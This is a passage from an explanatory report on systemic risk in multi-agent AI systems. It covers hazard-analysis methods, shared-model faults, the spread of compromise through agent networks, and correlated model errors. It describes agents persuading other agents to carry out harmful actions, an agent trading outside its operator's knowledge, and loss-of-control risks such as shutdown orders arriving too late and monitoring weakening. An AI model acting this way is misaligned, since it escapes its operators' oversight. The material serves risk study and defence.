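| IV | Entirely new kinds of system appear | Life and culture |

They exclude Type IV as out of scope and Type I because it covers only passive parts or fully deterministic systems, which engineers can specify and test in advance. The AWS outage is a counterexample. Its first failure occurred when two conventional programs acted in an unlucky order, with no feedback loop. An analyst who looked only for Types II and III could miss it.

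The rule for telling IIa from IIb is also unreliable. According to the study, a system is usually stable if its feedback includes both reinforcing and restraining signals, and unstable if it includes only one kind. But a thermostat receives only restraining feedback and normally keeps a room at a steady temperature.

A hypothetical street shows what the rule leaves out. One hundred homes share a transformer that can carry 400 kilowatts (kW). Together they use 100 kW for lighting, heating and appliances, and each has a battery that charges at 5 kW, so the transformer can supply 60 charging batteries at once. The price of electricity rises when many batteries charge and falls when few do, and the agents respond a quarter of an hour later. The price is steady when 25 batteries are charging. In the first column of results, the number charging moves to the other side of 25 each quarter-hour and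 ends up half as far from 25 as before. In the second column, it ends up 1.6 times as far.

| Quarter-hour | Batteries charging, weak response | Batteries charging, strong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | 28 | 51 |
| 3 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 25 | 65 |

Feedback is purely restraining in both columns, but the weak response settles while the strong one repeatedly overloads the transformer. Stability depends on how strongly, how late and in which direction the agents respond.

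The study's diagram language, Agentology, leaves out the same information. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for deterministic agents, probabilistic agents and people. Different lines show whether agents pass on information, communicate in both directions, or coordinate through changes in their surroundings. Process diagrams show the order of events, with dashed arrows for feedback and higher layers for emergent effects. The two versions of the street would have identical diagrams. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that Agentology has "a syntax but not semantics", meaning it has rules for drawing a system but none for working out how the system will behave. It is still useful because it makes analysts ask which agents receive the same signal. The study lists 17 risks, but how to prevent them was outside its scope.

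### Treating safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this model to find hazards in a design before an accident happens. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps, which the following example applies to the grid.

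The analyst first lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid. For the grid, these might be injury or death, damaged equipment, and homes without power. The next task is to name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two are enough here:

- **Overload:** part of the grid carries more power than its equipment can withstand.
- **Imbalance:** supply and demand differ by more than the grid can correct.

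"A battery agent malfunctions" would not qualify as a hazard, because it is a possible cause rather than a state of the grid. An analyst who started with malfunctions could easily overlook agents that cause an overload while working properly. A cold night would not qualify either, because designers cannot control the weather. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "no part of the grid may carry more power than its equipment can withstand", and adds a rule for limiting the damage if the constraint is violated.

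The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what information comes back. On the street, a market operator publishes prices, each battery agent starts or stops its charger, and the network operator can send the agents a limit. Each agent sees its battery's charge and the home's meter, while the network operator sees the transformer's load.

Every controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft that shakes as it extends its legs for landing. The computer mistakes the shaking for touchdown and disables the thrusters in mid-air, a command that would have been correct if the spacecraft had landed.

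In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four kinds of unsafe control action. The examples all concern a battery agent's command to charge.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a necessary command | Batteries stay idle while solar panels send out more power than the street's lines can carry | Overload |
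| It gives an unsafe command | Agents start charging although the transformer has no room for all of them | Overload |
| It gives the command too early or too late | Thousands of agents start in the same second, before power stations can respond | Imbalance |
| It stops the action too soon or continues it too long | Agents keep charging after the morning demand for power begins | Overload |

The fourth step is to construct loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect.

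### One low price and a hundred batteries

Suppose strong winds are due overnight, and at 10 PM the price falls below the limit each owner has set. All 100 batteries are low, so every agent starts charging. The street's load rises to 100 × 5 + 100 = 600 kW, 50% more than the transformer can carry, and a safety switch cuts off the street. A test of one agent alone would have shown a load of 105 kW.

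The unsafe control action is that agents start charging although the transformer has no room for all of them. It has several possible explanations:

1. The agents' process model is wrong. They treat a low price as a sign of spare capacity, but the price describes the whole region and not their street.
2. Feedback is missing. Each agent sees its own home's meter but not the load on the transformer.
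3. Feedback is late. The network operator receives a reading every 15 minutes, and the switch opens before the next one arrives.
4. A safe command has no effect. The network operator sends a limit, but a newer order from the aggregator replaces it.

Each explanation suggests a different fix. For the first two, designers could make each agent wait a random time before charging. If every battery needs two hours and the price stays low for eight, agents can choose a random start within the first six hours. About 33 batteries then charge at once for most of the night, and the load stays near 270 kW. But if the price is low for only two hours, every battery needs the whole period, so random waits don't help. A limit of 3 kW per battery would keep the load at 400 kW in either case, as long as the aggregator could not override it.

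The same four questions apply to the command that reconnects the street. When the network operator gives it, the batteries are still low, the price may still be low, and every agent starts again. The load returns to 600 kW and the switch opens a second time. As in the AWS outage, the failure continues unless the repair also deals with the waiting demand.

### How ordinary variations combine

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from the work a system does rather than from its commands. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as forecasting the wind, publishing a price and charging a battery, and describes each by up to six aspects.

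| Aspect | Meaning | For "charge the home battery" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | A price below the owner's limit |
| Output | What it produces | A fuller battery and more load on the transformer |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The battery has room for more charge |
| Resource | What it uses | Electricity and transformer capacity |
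| Control | What regulates it | The owner's settings and the network operator's limit |
| Time | When it must happen | The battery must be full by 7 AM |

Functions affect one another when the output of one becomes an aspect of another. For example, the published price is an output of the market and an input to charging. The analyst then asks how each output normally varies, and what happens if several variations coincide. Hollnagel calls the combined effect resonance, and it can occur without any function failing.

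On an ordinary evening, half of the street's batteries need charging, and the price is low enough for half of the owners to charge. If these two conditions are unrelated, 25 batteries charge. Cloudy days and very low prices are both normal.

| Evening | Batteries that need charging | Owners whose price limit is met | Batteries charging | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | Half | 25 | 225 kW |
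| After a cloudy day | 100 | Half | 50 | 350 kW |
| Very low price | 50 | All | 50 | 350 kW |
| Cloudy day, then very low price | 100 | All | 100 | 600 kW |

The transformer can handle either variation alone but not both together. A single storm might bring both, with clouds in the afternoon and strong wind at night. In FRAM, the analyst looks for such combinations but calculates the loads with ordinary arithmetic.

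The analysis also shows that the street is protected, without anyone having planned it, because the batteries start at different times on most evenings. They do so partly because their owners have chosen different price limits. An update that gave every agent the same default limit would remove this protection, even though each agent would still work as before. STPA identified missing feedback and conflicting orders, which a designer can fix, while FRAM explains why the street might have gone years without an overload.

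### What the methods need and miss

| | Scenarios with Agentology | STPA | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds | Ways in which many agents could drive a system into trouble together | Unsafe commands, missing feedback and unclear authority | Normal variations that are dangerous in combination |
| Needs | Examples from related fields | Agreed losses and a map of who controls what | Knowledge of how people and machines really work |
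| Misses | How strong the feedback is, and how to prevent the harm | Links that the analyst did not draw | Agents that deliberately evade controls, and variations that nobody has observed |

FRAM depends on observation, which is a serious problem before deployment. A company could watch how today's home batteries and control rooms behave, but it would have to guess how new agents will vary. STPA requires less data but a lot of labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies that labour, rather than the method's value, as the main obstacle to wider use.

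All three methods work less well when agents choose new actions or partners after the analysis. Suppose a battery agent finds a neighbour's car-charging agent and sells it power directly, without telling the aggregator. The control structure has no arrow for this sale, and the FRAM model has no corresponding link between functions. The Fraunhofer scenario includes agents that invent their own signals, but it can't be used to predict when they would do so or what they would arrange.

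Some of the STPA results would still hold after such a change. The list of unsafe commands would be out of date, but the transformer could still carry only 400 kW, whatever the agents had agreed. A limit that a device at the transformer enforces therefore stays valid longer than a rule for particular partners. An analyst can also treat "accept a new partner" as a command and ask the four questions about it. For example, an agent might accept a partner that ignores the network operator's limit, or drop a partner halfway through a delivery.

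This works best when one organisation has authority over the shared equipment. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which introduces a 2026 report by the Gradient Institute, distinguishes between singular governance, federated governance and open environments. It warns that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls reach. The network operator can protect its transformer but may have no authority over a trading agent in another country that moves the price.

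### Applications to AI agents, and evidence that the methods work

Published applications of STPA to AI have so far covered systems narrower in scope than a national grid. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines one language-model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak secret code. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis.

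Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and FRAM to a coding agent inside a typical AI company and found different problems with each. With STPA, they found that an order to shut the agent down could come too late because of a delayed warning or a slow approval procedure. With FRAM, they found that the safeguards could all weaken together. The same policies govern the developers, the agent, the code reviews and the monitoring, and the same pressure to work faster can loosen each of them over several months. They also saw a risk in replacing the model, since the monitoring would still be suited to the old one.

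FRAM normally assumes that machines vary little, but Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption for an AI agent. They worked from public documents and did not observe the work, so they present their findings as possible problems for a company to check. Nobody has yet confirmed that these problems occur in practice.

There is limited evidence that the methods find the right hazards. In McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, four analysts each applied a different method to the same hypothetical workplace. STPA matched a benchmark analysis best, identifying the largest number of correct hazards with the second-fewest false alarms. But because only one analyst used each method, this result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the quality of STPA. In other tests, analysts who repeated their own analysis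 got only weakly to moderately consistent results.

Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They think the methods still depend on such judgements but make them open to inspection. Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) proposes a standard form for loss scenarios that would help reviewers find gaps. Another option is to combine several analyses. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that a related method had high validity when they pooled the participants' results. If three analysts each found 60% of the hazards independently, together they would find 94%. They would find fewer if they had all learned from the same examples, and the pooled list would also contain all their false alarms.

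A better test would use real accidents. Researchers could give analysts the design of AWS's address system as it stood before October 2025, without mentioning the outage, and see how many found the defect. Analysts using STPA would ask what happens if an Enactor applies a plan too late, which fits this defect, but the fit is easy to see in hindsight. A blind test would also show how many harmless possibilities the analysts listed alongside the real one.

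### From simulation to limited release

Analysis on paper produces a list of possible failures, and fault injection needs a system that already exists. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), recommends testing in stages between the two, from simulation to limited release, so that agents must pass safer tests before they are placed where they could do serious harm. The report focuses mainly on validity, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) describes as whether an assessment measures what it is meant to measure.

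A simulation of the street costs little and can cover thousands of nights, but its validity depends on how its agents behave. If the programmer gives each simulated agent a slightly different reaction time, the batteries may never start together, and the street will look safe. Running 100 copies of the real agent would be a slower but better test. The company would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed, because results from simulated societies of agents vary greatly between models. In one such simulation, cited by Darius and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared resource. Only the most advanced models of the time ever kept it from running out, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs.

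The next stage could connect a few real batteries to a simulated street. This would reveal delays in the chargers and meters that the programmer did not know about.

A limited release can still miss the hazard if the company chooses the wrong homes. Suppose it has 10,000 customers on 100 streets like the one above and releases the agents to 5% of them. If it spreads the 500 agents evenly, each street gets five. If all five start at once, the load is still only 125 kW, so the trial will succeed even though the full release would fail. If the company instead equips every home on five streets, the same low price will raise the load on each street to 600 kW, and the trial will reveal the hazard.

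Concentrating the release could cause a real overload on those five streets, but the company can reduce the danger by limiting each battery to 1 kW at first. If all 100 batteries start together, the load is then 200 kW, including the 100 kW that the homes use for everything else, which is well within the transformer's capacity. Engineers can count how many agents responded at the same moment, then estimate the load at full power by allowing 5 kW for each of those agents and adding the same 100 kW. If all 100 responded, the estimate is 600 kW.

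Even this trial would not reveal an imbalance across the national grid. If 500 batteries start charging at 5 kW each, they add only 2.5 megawatts of demand, while 200,000 add 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. No limited release can reproduce a jump that large, so the company would have to simulate it and add agents slowly enough to compare the result of each step with the prediction.

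## Many agents built on one model: a financial stability analysis

The home batteries overloaded their street because every agent reacted to the same price. Agents that run on the same AI model share much more than a price, so a fault in the model is a common shock to all of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses such groups of agents with mathematics that economists developed for banks and loan portfolios.

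Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors wrote the monograph, dated 22 August 2026. The views in it are their own, not the Federal Reserve's, and they describe it as preliminary. It consists of definitions, proofs and simulations that check the proofs. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real deployment.

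### From one model to a population

Banks use the term "model risk" for the harm that can come from relying on a wrong or misused model. To manage it, a bank keeps a list of its models, has independent experts challenge each one, tests each under severe conditions and monitors each in use. Economists call this work microprudential because it protects one firm. Macroprudential work looks for risks to the whole system, such as an investment that many banks hold and that could ruin them all at once.

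Nagaraj and Lee apply the same step to AI agents. Their first chapter adapts the checks for a single model to a single agent, and their second adapts those checks to a population of agents.

| Check | For one agent | Added for a population |
|---|---|---|
| Register | How freely the agent acts, how much harm it could do, and whether anyone could undo it | Which model, prompts, tools and credentials it shares with others |
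| Adding up risks | The harm from this agent | Count a shared fault in full, and average only independent errors |
| Design | Limits on what the agent can do | Limits on how agents connect |
| Monitoring | Test the agent again when its model changes | Test every agent that uses the model |

They define a bad scenario and estimate how much the population would lose in it. They do not try to predict which agent will fail, because population-wide failures are too rare to predict from past cases.

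### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

The monograph measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of occurring in any month and causes a loss of 100 for each agent it hits. The expected loss is 1 per agent. The worst 5% of months consist of the 1% with the fault and 4% without it, so the average loss in those months is (1 × 100 + 4 × 0) ÷ 5 = 20.

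Losses depend heavily on whether each agent has its own fault or all of them share one. The table gives the loss per agent in the worst 5% of months.

| Number of agents | Each has its own independent fault | All share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 20 |

Independent faults average out. In a population of 1,000, about ten agents fail in a normal month and about 17 in a bad one, so the loss in a bad month is little more than the expected loss of 1. A shared fault hits either every agent or none, and the loss stays at 20 per agent however large the population is.

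The general result follows in the same way. Let *M* be the size of the shared shock, *p* its probability, *t* the share of worst outcomes and *μ* the average cost of each agent's independent errors. The average loss per agent is the shock plus the average of the independent errors. As the population grows, the second part approaches *μ*, while the first does not depend on the number of agents. If *p* is no larger than *t*, the tail loss therefore approaches

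*Mp*/*t* + *μ*

With *M* = 100, *p* = 0.01, *t* = 0.05 and *μ* = 0, this gives 20.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that operators should limit their dependence on any single model. By the same arithmetic, the benefit depends on how bad a month one considers. For example, a large population might be spread evenly over several models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing.

| Number of models | Loss per agent, worst 5% of months | Loss per agent, worst 1% of months |
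|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 14.4 |

With two models instead of one, a failure usually hits half as many agents but is almost twice as likely. With up to five models, every failure still falls within the worst 5% of months, so the average loss in those months does not change. A supervisor who used only that average would see no benefit from a second model, even though it nearly halves the loss in the worst 1% of months.

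### How far an outbreak spreads

A compromise can also start in one agent and spread. Nagaraj and Lee use percolation theory, the study of how things spread through random connections, to find out how far it would go. Each agent has links to *c* others on average, and each link passes on the compromise with probability *q*. Their product *β* = *cq* is the average number of agents that one compromised agent reaches directly. For example, five links with a transmission probability of 0.4 give *β* = 2.

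Let *S* be the share of agents that a large outbreak eventually reaches. A given agent has *c* links on average, and each brings it the compromise if the link transmits and the agent at the other end is part of the outbreak. The expected number of links that do so is *c* × *q* × *S* = *βS*. In a large random network this number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that it is zero is exp(−*βS*). An agent escapes only in that case, which means that 1 − *S* = exp(−*βS*), or

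*S* = 1 − exp(−*βS*)

When *S* is small, the right-hand side is roughly *βS*, so a large outbreak is possible only if *β* is above 1. This threshold is much like the one for false statements in teams of agents.

| *β* | Share of agents a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | none (no large outbreak) |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.6 | 64% |
| 2 | 80% |

The 80% figure applies only to outbreaks that take hold. At *β* = 2, about one in five compromises dies out after reaching a few agents.

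Operators can limit the damage by dividing the population into isolated segments. With ten equal segments, an outbreak that starts in one agent can reach at most 80% of one segment, or 8% of all agents. But an attacker who starts in all ten segments can still reach 80% of the population. Segments also give no protection against a fault in a shared model, because the fault is present in every segment from the start.

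The 8% figure assumes that agents replace the links they lose with new ones inside their segment. If the operator cut the links between segments and agents did not replace them, each agent would keep about a tenth of its connections. *β* would drop from 2 to 0.2, and no large outbreak could occur. The benefit of segments therefore depends on how agents reorganise their work afterwards.

The random network is also an idealisation. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold, but not at exactly the same value. An operator who looks only at the average number of links can miss the effect of hubs, such as the manager in a star. Suppose 90% of agents have one link and 10% have eleven. The average is two, so with a transmission probability of 0.4 an operator would calculate *β* = 0.8 and expect every outbreak to die out. But 55% of link ends belong to the well-connected agents, so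 a compromise that spreads along a link often reaches an agent with ten other links. On average, a newly compromised agent has 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 onward links and infects 5.5 × 0.4 = 2.2 more agents, which is far above the threshold.

### Persuasion as a second channel

Some links are technical, such as a shared password or tool, and others are messages. A compromised agent can send another agent a request with a plausible reason, and the second agent then carries it out with its own legitimate permissions.

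Suppose a compromised agent compromises an average of 0.7 others through technical links and another 0.5 through persuasion. Neither channel could sustain a large outbreak alone, but together they give *β* = 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches 31% of agents. An operator who examined only the technical links would have wrongly judged the network safe from large outbreaks.

According to Nagaraj and Lee, this sum applies only if a persuaded agent then spreads the compromise through both channels. An agent that has only heard a false reason has no stolen password or malicious file to pass on, so it can only repeat the reason. In that case, the threshold depends on the larger of the two numbers, and since 0.7 is below 1, no large outbreak occurs. One compromised agent leads on average to 3.3 technically compromised agents, counting itself, and 3.3 persuaded ones, or about seven in all,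 however large the population is.

They think the condition usually holds when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents read, but they have no data on this. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash forwarded the link to a tester's document, which is evidence only that a persuaded agent can pass on the persuasion.

Segments have to separate both access and messages. If an operator isolates passwords and tools but lets every agent message every other, an agent in one segment can still persuade agents in all the others. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents should be able to tell their owner's instructions from text that another agent wrote, and that a request from another agent should never carry the owner's authority. An operator can also restrict which agents may message each other.

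Messages can create a shared risk even when every agent runs on a different model. Suppose each agent loses an average of 10 from its own errors, plus a fraction *λ* of its peers' average loss. The average loss *L* satisfies *L* = 10 + *λL*, so *L* = 10/(1 − *λ*). If agents ignore one another in normal months, *L* is 10. If *λ* rises to 0.5 in a crisis, *L* doubles to 20. With a crisis in 1% of months, the expected loss is 10.1, but the worst 5% of months average 12. Adding agents does not remove this gap, and diversifying the models would not help because they are already all different.

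This result holds only if agents defer to one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite Hansen and Lee (2025), who repeated a test of herd behaviour with language models but did not vary stress. The models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. However, models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

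### Stress tests from two directions

To measure how exposed a population is, Nagaraj and Lee adapt an index that economists use to compare the cash a bank could raise in a crisis with the cash its creditors could demand. Their containment-mismatch index compares the harm that agents could cause with the harm that safeguards could prevent or reverse:

mismatch = (active share of the agents' reach × reach) − (working share of the safeguards × capacity)

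For instance, suppose a company's refund agents can make 100 wrong payments an hour with the permissions they normally use, and its staff can reverse 150. In a calm period the agents make use of 30% of their reach and the staff work at full capacity. The mismatch is 0.3 × 100 − 1 × 150 = −120, so the staff have plenty of room. In a crisis, permissions that nobody normally uses become active and raise the agents' reach to 220%, while overloaded staff manage only 40% of their capacity. The mismatch becomes 2.2 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = +160. The company has changed nothing, but the harm now exceeds what its staff can undo. (The percentages are the monograph's illustrative ones.)

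The index never offsets one kind of harm against another, so spare capacity to reverse payments cannot make up for a leak of private data. It also leaves out irreversible harm, because no later repair can cancel it. The operator instead sets a maximum acceptable probability for irreversible harm.

This is a bottom-up test, because it starts from what each agent can do. A top-down test estimates the total risk from a few figures an operator can observe, such as the share of agents on one model, the number of steps agents take between human checks, the time since the last review and how freely agents can message one another. Nagaraj and Lee recommend running both. They prove that the two agree exactly when the observed figures contain all the information that matters for the bottom-up result. In their simulation, the top-down figures explained 95% of the variation in risk when nothing was missing,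 but only 53% when a hidden factor was present. A gap between the two tests is therefore a reason to look for something the top-down test has left out.

Agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence. In the proof, the bottom-up result is the true risk, but a real bottom-up test covers only the links that someone has listed. If both tests omit the same shared supplier, they can agree and both be wrong, just as two invoice checkers could agree on an outdated price.

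The top-down test also needs records of past incidents, and there may be none. Suppose a population has run for 100 months without a shared fault. This would happen 37% of the time if the true probability of a shared fault were 1% a month, and about 5% of the time if it were 3%. The record is therefore compatible with a tail loss anywhere from 0 to about 60 in the earlier example. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such quantities the main unsolved problem, and advise operators to assume a range of values and see how much the results change.

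### Is prevention the only remedy?

The monograph's central claim is that monitoring, review and repair cannot lower the shared risk of irreversible harm, and that only structural prevention can. By this they mean either removing the agents' ability to take the harmful action or reducing the share of agents that one fault can affect. If a fault makes every exposed agent take an action that costs 100, the tail loss in the first example becomes

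20 × (share of agents exposed) × (share of harmful actions still possible)

Halving either share halves the tail loss from 20 to 10. Review isn't in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume it comes too late to stop an irreversible action. They acknowledge that this assumption describes only one way of arranging controls. If reviewers can block the action in time, review can partly replace prevention. If they stopped 90% of such actions even during a shared fault, the tail loss would fall from 20 to 2.

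The monograph's first simulation includes reviewers of this kind, who block 90% of the harmful actions they check. They reduce the chance of an irreversible transfer to about 0.066% per session, but extra review does not lower it further. At a million sessions a year, that leaves about 660 irreversible transfers. The simulation supports the narrower claim that review can reduce the risk considerably but cannot bring it close to zero when agents act very often.

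A shared fault also gives reviewers an unusual number of actions to check at once. If 1,000 agents attempt a harmful action in the same hour and reviewers can check only 100, the other 900 actions either go ahead unchecked or wait. Making them wait prevents the harm but stops the service, as happened with the robotaxis in San Francisco.

Nagaraj and Lee count such a rule as prevention. In their hospital example, mandatory human approval of high-risk decisions is a preventive control because the agent cannot complete the action alone. The claim that only prevention works is therefore partly a matter of definition, since they classify any review that holds an action until someone approves it as prevention. Operators should check whether each irreversible action actually waits for its reviewer, and what happens when the reviewer is late.

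Their chapter's later section on interaction adds a third remedy, restricting who may message whom. This lowers the share of agents exposed if one agent can persuade another to take part in a harmful action.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Spreading agents over several models helps only if the models fail on different occasions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

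| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer, observed | Same wrong answer, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore give less protection as substitutes for one another.

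These percentages show how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They may also overstate how much the models have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and occasionally the question itself is at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

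Shared mistakes limit what a group of models can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar result when twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting brought less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and no group beat the best single model. Groups of different models did better than copies of the same one, but varying the prompts made almost no difference.

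For a population of agents, the failures that matter most are those where every model fails at once, and comparing models in pairs can understate how often this happens. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions. A standard formula, also used in finance to price bundles of loans, predicted a far lower figure from the correlations between pairs, even when only one model from each company was included. The estimate rests on just 16 questions in one set and six in another. Even so, Nagaraj and Lee's first simulation links agents' failures with the same type of formula, so it could also understate how often all of them fail.

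Some pairs of models do make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. Most had very similar patterns of error, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. An operator that wants a second model should therefore measure how much the models' errors overlap on its own tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a different company name is poor evidence of different errors, because companies train on much of the same public text and test against the same benchmarks. The paper also cites a more encouraging experiment, in which a vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

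All these tests measure mistakes in answers, so they provide little information about the effects of a faulty update or an outage at one company. Other companies' models would keep running, however similar their exam results were. A second supplier therefore protects better against faults at one supplier than against mistakes that both models learned from the same sources.

Models may also act alike when no answer is wrong. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models' choices in coordination games were much more alike than people's, even without a reward for agreeing. In a market, similar choices can reinforce one another. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models investors whose advisory agents run on a few models. When many agents recommend selling, the price falls, and the lower price enters every agent's next risk check. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier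 Systems* (2026) likewise finds a shared risk in simulated markets, and adding more agents does not remove it. The simple example, in which a shared fault always costs each agent 100, leaves out this feedback between agents' choices and prices.

### What diversity costs

A second model is usually less accurate than the best one, and its extra errors add to the operator's costs every day. In the earlier example, suppose a company moves half its agents to a model whose ordinary errors cost 2 more per agent each month. The average cost rises by 1, which doubles the expected loss from 1 to 2, but the loss in the worst 1% of months falls from 100 to 51.5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the company could survive a loss of 100. The company must also test both models, and an attacker can target either one.

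Kim and colleagues found the same conflict in a simulated job market, where companies used language models to rank real CVs. The companies hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, although those models shared more errors than models picked at random. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every company used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

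When 20 companies each picked a model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the companies had chosen applicants independently, the share would have been 0.3%. Some of those rejected by every company may have been unsuitable.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a single algorithm makes such exclusion more likely, and warn against relying on the analogy to a single-crop field. They write about fairness in decisions such as hiring and lending. Their doubts do not change the calculations for a shared fault, but they are a reason not to treat diversity as good in itself.

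A company could avoid most of the daily cost by using its best model for all normal work and keeping a second one in reserve. The reserve model would help in an outage, which everyone notices, but much less if the first model started giving plausible but wrong answers, because someone would have to discover the fault before switching.

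## Stability as a written requirement in mobile networks and banking

The less disruption a company's users can tolerate, the faster it must detect a fault and switch to its reserve model. Network engineers and bank regulators try to write down limits on disruption in advance, so that someone can later check whether an operator has kept to them.

Engineers usually start with a service-level objective, a target for something they can measure over a set period. For example, a booking service might aim to answer 99.9% of requests within two seconds over 30 days. If requests arrive evenly, this allows about 43 minutes of complete failure. One 43-minute outage and 43 one-minute outages would both meet the objective. The objective also does not measure whether the answers are right, so a prompt confirmation for a room that does not exist counts as a success.

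### When a healthy-looking service is wrong

Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026) propose a remedy for this second weakness in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*. Their example is an AI agent that manages network connections with a guaranteed maximum delay and no lost data. An operator states a goal, and the agent chooses a path, reserves capacity and changes equipment settings.

Suppose a factory orders a connection with a delay of at most 10 milliseconds. The agent plans it using a ten-minute-old reading that shows spare capacity on a link, but another company has since reserved that capacity. While the other company sends little data, the factory's delay stays at 4 milliseconds and every monitor shows a healthy service. Once both send as much data as they have paid for, the delay exceeds the limit even though no equipment has failed, because the agent relied on capacity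 that was already reserved.

Erman and colleagues want every service to have a reliability profile, a contract that states what its operator must check, record, recover and audit. A separate description lists everything the service may do. The table is a simplified version of the profile they wrote for the connection manager.

| Stage | What the agent records | What a checking program looks for |
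|---|---|---|
| Accept the request | The request and the version of the policy in force | The policy was still valid |
| Plan | The plan, the model version and the age of the data | The data were fresh enough |
| Reserve | The tentative reservation and a safe way to repeat or cancel it | No reservation is in an unclear state |
| Commit | A key that links the action to its plan and authorisation | One such record exists before anything outside changes |
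| Act | The effect and its confirmation | No effect has happened twice without a correction |
| Run in a reduced mode | The reason, the restrictions and the conditions for ending it | Safety and authority rules still apply |
| Close | The final outcome | Nothing is unfinished unless a person knows about it |

The second row would have revealed the factory's problem before the delay rose, if someone had defined "fresh enough". If a link's spare capacity changes at random once an hour on average, a ten-minute-old reading is out of date about 15% of the time and a one-minute-old reading less than 2% of the time. An operator can use such figures to set the age limit.

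Recovery depends on the same records. If an agent crashes halfway through a job, its successor can use them to see which actions took effect and whether to finish the job or undo it. The records include an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when an agent repeats a request. With this key, the payment agent in the booking network would have recognised the second request as a copy and charged the traveller only once.

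Under the profile, a missing record counts as a fault in itself. Erman and colleagues suggest that a system without a valid profile should not receive unrestricted autonomy, and that riskier actions should wait for the checking program's approval. To save storage, a controller keeps only the mandatory records during normal operation and adds detail when it detects signs of trouble, such as repeated retries. It uses different thresholds for adding and removing detail to avoid constant switching.

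The design has no test results yet. The paper lists five claims for others to test and states what would refute each one. For instance, one claim fails if the checking program finds nothing that ordinary monitoring would have missed. The paper does not cover deliberate falsification of records. It also acknowledges that several agents can oscillate or retry in step even when each one conforms to its profile. A profile can therefore make each service accountable, but keeping the network stable requires separate limits for the network as a whole.

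### Three layers of control

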